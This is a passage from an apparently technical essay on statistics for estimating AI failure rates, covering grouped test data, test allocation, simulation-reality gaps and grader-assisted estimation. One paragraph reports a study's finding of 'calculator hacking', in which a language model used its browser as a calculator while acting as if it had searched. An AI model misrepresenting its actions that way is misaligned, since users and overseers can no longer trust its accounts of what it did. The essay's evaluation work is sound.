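The calculations above count independent demands, but test demands often come in groups, such as people in one image or images from one drive. If the demands come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, their effective sample size, counted in independent demands, is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

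If each image contains four pedestrians and outcomes within an image have a correlation of 0.3, a test of 10,000 pedestrians provides about as much information as 5,300 independent ones, and its 25 failures provide about as much as 13 independent failures.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show how large the effect can be for AI agents. They simulated an agent that attempts each of 20 tasks 20 times, with each task's success probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent succeeded in 48% of the 400 runs. Treating every run as a separate task gives a standard error of 0.025, but grouping the runs by task gives 0.073, nearly three times as large, so the 400 runs estimate the success rate about as precisely as single runs on 47 independent tasks would.

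More runs would hardly help. If the tasks' success probabilities have variance τ² and there are M tasks with N runs each, the variance of the average is

τ²/M + (average of ρᵢ(1 − ρᵢ))/(NM)

where ρᵢ is now the success probability of task i. Extra runs shrink only the second term, so the standard error in the simulation could never fall much below 0.071 without new tasks. The 0.073 applies to a claim about tasks in general. For a claim about those 20 tasks alone, only the second term matters, and the standard error is 0.020.

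Grouping also affects tests of whether cells differ. Milletarì and Kundu report results for an open-weight model, Qwen-3.8-27b, on about 100 tasks in each of five business settings. It succeeded 64% of the time in retail and between 46% and 53% in the other four, with standard errors of 3 to 4 points that allow for repeated runs. A chi-squared test using those standard errors gives a statistic of 14.9, above the threshold of 9.5, so the settings differ. Without retail, the statistic is 2.9, below the threshold of 7.8, so the test shows no clear difference among the other four. Counting each run as a new task would shrink the standard errors and could make those four appear to differ too.

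The correlation between errors may depend on the condition. *The missing link* (2021), a safety argument for car perception, considers a system that misjudges an oncoming car's position in several successive frames. It treats errors caused by rain or snow as independent from frame to frame, but not errors caused by a reflective car body, because the reflection persists. A hundred frames of one shiny car are therefore closer to one demand than to a hundred. The assumption about rain is also doubtful, since a drop on the lens can last for many frames. An assessor should calculate the effective sample size separately for each cell and collect fresh data for a suspicious cell from new drives rather than from more frames of the same drives.

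### Human categories and the network's view

Most assessors take their cells from the written ODD, using categories such as rain or night. People can understand these categories, and a car can often detect them while driving. They are useful only if they also separate demands on which the model rarely fails from those on which it fails more often.

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a 2024 position paper from the University of York, Ryan and McDermid argue that conditions that are difficult for people, such as fog, need not be difficult for a neural network, which receives arrays of numbers. Their examples include a detector that mistook street art on a building for a bus, and the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. They argue that describing the operational design domain (ODD)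 in ever more detail could create false confidence, and that engineers should work out from the model itself where it performs reliably, though they are unsure how feasible this is.

If Ryan and McDermid are right, many cells defined by human categories are far from homogeneous, and more test data would not fix that. But two examples don't show how often human categories fail. One of them, a person pushing a bicycle, is easy to describe in human terms, so it could equally support a finer list of conditions. Herd and colleagues found poor recall in fog at dawn or dusk, which shows that human categories can work. The chi-squared test gives a partial check, because categories unrelated to the model's errors would not produce differences larger than chance.

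### Domains learned from data

Another approach derives the operating domain from records of real use. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded situation as a point whose coordinates are measurements such as altitude and speed. They place a bell-shaped curve, called a *kernel*, around each point. If αᵢ(x) is the height of curve i at a new situation x, the situation's overall score is

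α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x))…

The score is close to 1 near recorded situations and falls towards 0 far from them. A situation counts as inside the domain if its score exceeds a threshold. The method sets this threshold from held-out records so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share.

Christensen and colleagues tried this on a system that warns pilots of collisions, using 622,110 recorded situations for its vertical component. With the threshold set to exclude 10% of situations like those recorded, over 99% of the test situations the method accepted were inside the known domain. But it accepted only 59% of the test situations inside that domain, because the records did not cover large parts of it.

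The method draws one boundary around the whole domain and doesn't divide it into cells with separate error rates, so it can't replace a partition. Christensen and colleagues also stress that the boundary shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. A dangerous situation that occurs often would fall inside it. For an assessor who already has a partition, the score is most useful for checking coverage. For example, it could show that all the demands in a "night rain" cell come from light rain on lit streets.

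### Very small cells in the input space

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides the space of possible inputs into tiny cells instead of using human categories. In its main example, a classifier has to label points in a square. The closest two points with different correct labels are about 0.004 apart, so the cells have sides of 0.004, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. At that size, all the points in a cell should have the same correct label.

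No realistic test could include enough labelled demands in each cell to count failures. The method instead tests the classifier's *robustness* to small changes by generating random points in each cell and measuring how often it labels them wrongly. It then estimates each cell's share of use from the data, weights the cell's error rate by that share, and adds up the results as usual. This takes computing time instead of human labelling, and a shortage of failures is no longer the main obstacle.

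Finding the correct label for each cell is difficult. A cell that contains a labelled point takes that point's label, and a cell with conflicting labels counts as failing every time. An empty cell takes the label the classifier gives most often there, so if the classifier is consistently wrong in that cell, the method records no failures for it.

| Data | Cells evaluated | Error on test data | Estimated overall rate |
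|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse points | 62,500 | 8.0% | 0.83% |
| Main example | 62,500 | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Dense points | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 170,000 | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 23,000 | 8.5% | 23.4% |

The method assumes that its data represent real use. If the test data do too, the test error is already an unbiased estimate of the overall rate, and the method's estimate needs an explanation when it is only a quarter or a tenth as large. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifiers' robustness. The labels of empty cells are probably part of the reason, because the gap is widest where the data are sparsest. For images, the method's estimate is too high instead, perhaps because the random changes inside a cell are unlike those that real images undergo.

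The published upper limit for the main example, 0.4899%, is also barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. It matches the method's formula only if the column labeled as variances contains standard deviations. If those figures are variances, the limit should be about 0.88%.

The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. At 250 divisions each, three dimensions make 15.6 million cells and eight make about 10¹⁹. Dong and colleagues, who extended the method, expect most empty cells to stay empty forever, because few cells correspond to images that could physically occur. Zhao and colleagues suggest evaluating only the most heavily used cells and assuming the worst about the rest. But if the rest made up 1% of use and the assessor assumed that every demand there failed, the bound on the overall rate could not fall below 1%, four times the raw error rate of the detector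 in the running example. Dong and colleagues instead evaluate a random sample of the cells around known data points, which avoids evaluating every cell but leaves out regions that the data don't cover.

Robustness checks are a weak substitute for observed failures for estimating an error rate. They are better at finding cases that people group under one condition but that place different demands on the model. For example, if small changes to an image often make the detector fail on people in dark coats at night, engineers have good reason to split the night condition, provided they then measure the detector's error rate on new drives.

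## Whether more testing in rare conditions can replace pooling

An assessor who doesn't trust evidence borrowed from other conditions can run more tests in the condition itself. The fog cell has only 20 demands because the testers took whatever weather they got, and they could test again on every foggy night of the winter. Whether that would be enough depends on how low a failure rate they want to claim.

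### Dividing up 10,000 demands

Suppose the makers repeat the test of the pedestrian detector and choose how many of the 10,000 demands to run in each cell. They still weight the cell rates by the operating mix, so the variance of the overall rate is

Σ wᵢ²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ

One more demand in cell i lowers this variance by about wᵢ²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ². If the reduction were larger in one cell than in another, moving a demand there would lower the variance further, so at the optimum the reduction is the same in every cell. That makes nᵢ proportional to wᵢ√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), a rule that Jerzy Neyman published in 1934 and statisticians call *Neyman allocation*.

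Other claims need different allocations of test demands. After a test with no failures, the joint bound on the overall rate is 3 × max(wᵢ/nᵢ). This is lowest when wᵢ/nᵢ is the same in every cell, so the demands should be allocated in proportion to the operating mix. If the claim is about each cell separately, a cell with no failures has a bound of 3/nᵢ, so equal bounds need equal numbers of demands. The table applies all three rules, assuming that the cell rates from the first test are the true rates.

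| Aim | Clear day | Clear night | Rain by day | Rain or fog at night | Standard error of overall rate (points) | Overall bound if no failures | Highest cell bound if no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 6,000 | 2,500 | 1,200 | 300 | 0.082 | 0.10% | 1.0% |
| Most precise overall rate | 2,272 | 3,404 | 2,536 | 1,788 | 0.056 | 0.053% | 0.17% |
| Lowest overall bound | 4,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.060 | 0.030% | 0.30% |
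| Equal cell bounds | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0.057 | 0.048% | 0.12% |

Any of the three rules is much better than the original test, which ran 60% of its demands on clear days. With Neyman allocation, about 4,650 demands would estimate the overall rate as precisely as the original 10,000 did. The rules barely differ in precision, but the bounds they can support differ a lot. A maker who expects to need claims about single conditions loses almost no precision by testing all four equally. Equal testing would also produce about 50 failures instead of 25, because more of the demands would occur in conditions where the detector is weak.

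Cost changes the allocation too. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) gives a version of Neyman's rule that divides each cell's share by the square root of the cost of one demand there. If a demand in rain or fog at night costs nine times as much as a demand in any other cell, that cell's share relative to the others should be a third of what it would be if costs were equal.

Hait mainly studies testing in which people watch the results and stop when they have seen enough. Stopping this way can make ordinary confidence intervals miss the true value too often, so he uses *confidence sequences*, intervals that stay valid whenever the tester stops. When testers want such an interval for every cell and build the overall one by adding them up, the best allocation is roughly proportional to the two-thirds power of Neyman's quantity. For the detector, this allocation is about 2,360,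 3,090, 2,540 and 2,010 demands, which is between the Neyman and the equal allocation. But with J equally weighted cells, the overall interval is at least √J times as wide as one from a pooled test of the same size, so at least twice as wide for four cells.

### Planning with unknown rates

Neyman's rule requires the failure rates that the test is meant to measure. Makers can use rates from an earlier test, but *TS-Neyman* (2026) warns that this can assign too many tests to cells whose early results varied a lot by chance. When failures are rare, the rule can also give a cell too few tests. Fog at night had no failures in 20 demands, so its estimated variance is zero and the rule would assign it no further tests. *TS-Neyman* avoids this by drawing a plausible variance for each cell from the current belief about it, then testing where the drawn variances imply the largest gain. Cells with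 little data therefore keep getting tests until their variances are better known.

A wrong guess about a cell's failure rate doesn't bias the estimate of the overall rate, as long as testers pick demands at random within each cell. It wastes only a little of the test budget, because the allocation rule uses the square root of the guessed rate, so a guess four times too high doubles the cell's share relative to other cells.

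The possible gain over a simple random sample is also limited. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) grouped benchmark questions by how much a small model's answers varied in meaning, then used a sample to estimate a larger model's accuracy. Equal and proportional allocation each cut the mean squared error by about 9%, and an approximate Neyman rule cut it by about 16%. For the detector, Neyman allocation lowers the variance by 14% compared with random demands from real use. A random sample is nearly as good for estimating only the overall rate, and it doesn't require dividing demands into cells.

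### The cost of a claim about every cell

Targeted testing works well for moderate claims. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate in fog is below 1% takes 299 demands without a failure, which a few weeks of foggy nights might supply. Safety claims are often much stricter. Showing with the same confidence that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. Making that claim for each of eight cells takes about 240,000, while making it only for the overall rate takes about 30,000 if the test matches the operating mix.

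Ehrenberger gives an example in *Operating Experience of Programs and Changing Demand Profile*. A program has completed 30,000 runs without a failure, which supports an overall failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Only 3,000 of those runs followed the rarest of its four paths through the code, so the bound for that path is 1 in 1,000.

Making eight claims at once does not raise the requirement above 240,000 demands. If even one cell has a failure rate above 1 in 10,000, that cell has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the whole set does too. But the detector must be far better than the claim to be likely to pass in every cell. If its true failure rate were 1 in 20,000 everywhere, half the limit, it would pass in a given cell about 22% of the time and in all eight about six times in a million. For an 80% chance of passing everywhere, its failure rate would have to be below about 1 in a million,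 a hundred times better than the claim. Allowing one failure per cell makes a good detector less likely to fail the test but raises the requirement to about 47,000 demands per cell.

A software update can then reset the count. Ehrenberger's calculation requires identical code in the old and new uses, and Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that changes to a driving system's software can require new evidence. Collecting 240,000 suitable demands at 2,000 a day takes four months, so a maker who updates the detector every quarter and restarts the count each time would never finish. An assessor who is nearly certain that the new version is no worse can reuse part of the old record, as with the car that moved to a second city, but this again borrows evidence, between versions instead of conditions.

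### Simulated and staged tests

Makers can produce rare conditions instead of waiting for them. They can spray water over a test track, send dummies across it at night, or render fog in a simulator and run 30,000 demands overnight. The results count towards the cell only if the detector fails as often in the simulated condition as in the real one. Engineers will overestimate the detector's reliability if the simulator is too easy, and look for faults that don't exist on the road if it is too hard.

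Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco found both errors in one set of experiments (*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2025). They drove a small robot car around indoor tracks with obstacles, then repeated the runs in a simulated copy. They also tried *mixed reality*, which inserts virtual obstacles into the real camera or depth images. They tested two driving systems, one with separate parts for perception and planning, and one that used a single neural network to turn camera images into steering.

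| Test | Failures in reality | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts, hard track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Single network, hard track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Single network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The counts are very small, and only the second row shows a clear difference on its own. But the researchers traced the first row's real failures to perception: when they gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, it had no failures in eight real runs or eight simulated ones. This counts against simulated tests of a pedestrian detector, which only does perception. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) describes developers who make a similar distinction, holding that a simulator may be good enough for testing planning or control but unsuitable for testing perception. Mixed reality looks more promising for fog because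 testers could add virtual pedestrians to real foggy footage, but a match on two indoor tracks is weak evidence for that.

Few researchers have checked whether failure rates in simulation match those in reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Of these, 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight reported how often the system passed its tests or needed a human to take over.

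The largest direct comparison is for language models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automatic grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies to predict how often each would occur after release. Once the model was released, the researchers ran the same grader on its real conversations. Across three releases, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

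The worst prediction for GPT-5.4, for "calculator hacking", was too low by a factor of 21. In this behavior, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues found that the largest errors came mainly from differences between the test set-up and the live product, such as how tools behaved. If the set-up had matched the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

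A correlation of 0.91 is good enough for ranking problems, but a five-fold mismatch in rates matters a great deal in a safety claim. If 30,000 clean demands in simulation show a rate below 0.01%, the field rate could be 0.05% with a five-fold mismatch, or 0.21% with a 21-fold mismatch. Running more simulations doesn't reduce the mismatch. The comparison also covers kinds of failure, not operating conditions, so it doesn't show how well a simulation would predict the rate in one rare condition.

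For a new software version, the old version's field record may be as useful as simulation. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation forecasts with the assumption that each rate would stay the same as in the previous release. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 categories and no better overall by the measure they had chosen in advance. It did better where behaviour had changed, and was closer for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates moved by a factor of 1.5 or more.

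Replaying real conversations also produces rare inputs only as often as they occur in use. In a related test on about 100,000 public conversations, OpenAI calculated that a failure had to occur in roughly 0.003% of replies to have a 95% chance of being seen at least once, which follows from the rule of three. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of targeted testing that oversamples risky conversations and then corrects for this by weighting the results by the operating mix.

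### A cheap grader with a human check

Sometimes the demands already exist and the expensive part is deciding which ones failed. A company may have a million logged conversations but only enough money for people to read a few thousand. *Prediction-powered estimation* lets an automatic grader mark everything and uses a small human-graded sample to correct its bias. Write f for the grader's mark and y for the human's, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Then

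estimated rate = (average of f over all demands) + (average of y − f over the human-graded sample)

Suppose a chatbot has handled 20,000 billing disputes and the grader marks 8% as failures. People check 200 at random. The grader marked 18 of these as failures, but only 12 were, so it overstates the rate by 3 percentage points and the corrected estimate is 5%. The estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the grader is, provided the checked sample is random. Its standard error is 1.2 points, compared with 1.7 if the company ignored the grader and used only the 12 failures in 200.

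The gain from using the grader depends on how often it disagrees with the human. When failures are rare, the variance of the human-only rate is roughly p/n, and the variance of the correction is roughly d/n, where d is the share of demands on which they disagree. The grader therefore helps only if it disagrees with people less often than the system fails. The pedestrian detector missed 0.25% of its test demands, so the grader would have to agree with people on more than 99.75% of them. If it disagreed on 1%, using it would double the standard error.

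A common refinement multiplies the grader's contribution by a number λ, which researchers choose from the human-graded sample. At λ = 0 the estimate ignores the grader, and at λ = 1 it is the formula above. With the best λ, the variance is 1 − ρ² times the human-only variance, where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of marks. However, the best λ has to be estimated from the sample. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed data, the method beats using n human grades alone only if ρ exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 grades and 0.06 for 300. The paper also finds that choosing λ and calculating the interval from the same sample tends to make the interval too narrow.

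### Smoothing the corrected rates

The correction for a cell is noisy when people have graded only a few of its demands. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker combine the correction with shrinkage. They correct the grader's average in each cell, then pull the corrected rate towards the rate a regression predicts from that average. They pull more strongly where the corrected rate is less precise.

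This partly answers the objection to pooling fog with other conditions. If the grader marks more failures in fog, the model pulls the fog estimate towards a higher rate rather than the average of all conditions.

Kawano and colleagues tested the method on two datasets in which every true outcome was known. The first has 9,324 benchmark questions in 34 task types, and the system under test was the language model phi-4. They drew 10% of the questions, about 27 per type, and repeated this 100 times. In place of a grader, they used either one earlier model's results on the same questions or the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly. The table gives the typical error in a task type's estimated accuracy, in percentage points.

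| Method | Prediction from a mathematics model (ρ = 0.31) | Prediction from a small general model (ρ = 0.33) | Prediction from past difficulty (ρ = 0.61) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers only | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Plain correction (λ = 1) | 10.6 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| Tuned correction | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Tuned correction with smoothing | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| The same, also grouping related task types | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

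When predictions were weak, the plain correction did worse than using no predictions. Pooling without predictions barely improved on using the sampled answers alone, so most of the gain came from the extra information about each task type.

The second dataset, PRISM, has 68,371 replies from 21 language models in three types of conversation, each rated from 1 to 100 by the person who received it. With about 108 ratings in each of the 63 cells, estimates from ratings alone had a typical error of 2.5 points. Adding smoothing, an automatic judge and facts about the conversation, such as reply length, reduced the error to 1.5 points. In one sample, these additions narrowed the average interval from 15 points to 7 in the quarter of cells with the least precise ratings.

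An assessor doesn't know the true rates and so needs another way to choose a method. Kawano and colleagues split the sample into five parts, fit each method to four, and compare its estimates with the average in the fifth. That average has sampling error, so the uncorrected comparison overstates the method's error, by a factor of four on PRISM. Estimating this extra error and subtracting it brought the reported error to within 7% of the true one. Choosing by the uncorrected comparison led to equally good methods, so the correction is useful mainly for judging whether the chosen estimates are accurate enough.

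In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) share information about the grader instead of the rates. They studied whether language models gave different answers to election questions when told the user's race or party. Each of their 72 tasks compared one model's answers under two descriptions of the user. For each task, people judged how similar in meaning the answers were in 40 pairs. Five people judged each pair, giving 14,400 judgements in total.

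For each task, the method uses the other 71 to learn a curve that converts the automatic grader's scores into human ones. It then corrects the remaining bias with the task's own 40 pairs. This narrowed the intervals. A poor curve doesn't bias the result, because the final correction never uses another task's human grades. The true averages were unknown, so the human data can't show whether the narrower intervals were still reliable. In a trial that used one language model in place of the human judges, intervals for small samples contained the true value too rarely when the method also tuned λ. Fixing λ at 1 improved this.

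Emmenegger and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the learned curve beats tuning λ only if the relation between the two sets of scores is not a straight line. A pass/fail grader has only two possible scores, and two points always lie on a straight line, so sharing its calibration across conditions can't improve on tuning λ. Makers who want this gain need a grader that gives finer scores.

### Weak graders in rare conditions

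Neither study involved failures as rare as the pedestrian detector's. In the fog cell, people found no failures in 20 demands, so the human marks don't vary and their correlation with the grader's marks can't be estimated. Tuning λ within the cell sets it to zero and gives an estimated rate of zero with no apparent uncertainty. Fixing λ at 1 doesn't help much. If a larger, slower model reviewed footage of 2,000 foggy demands and marked 3% as misses, but none of the 20 that people checked, the formula would give 3%, again with no apparent uncertainty, although nobody had confirmed any of those misses.

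The grader is also likely to be least accurate in rare conditions. If fog hides a pedestrian from the detector, it may hide the same pedestrian from the model that grades the footage. Human checks are supposed to catch these shared errors, but if the detector misses 5% of people in fog and the grader notices none of those misses, a sample of 20 human checks may well find none either. Smoothing would then pull the estimate towards a rate based on the grader's labels, which show none of the misses.

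A better use of the grader is to decide which demands people should check. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) applies Neyman's rule to a similar problem, dividing human coding between groups of items already scored by a machine. In fog, people could check all 60 demands that the grader marked as misses, plus 299 random ones from the other 1,940. If 20 of the 60 are real misses and none of the 299 are, the confirmed misses make up 1% of the 2,000 demands, and misses among the unmarked demands could add almost another 1%, for an upper limit of about 2%. Checking 359 demands at random would turn up about four misses if the true rate were 1%, and would give an upper limit of about 2.5%. Using the grader lowers the limit somewhat, but 299 of the 359 human checks still go to looking for misses that it did not mark.
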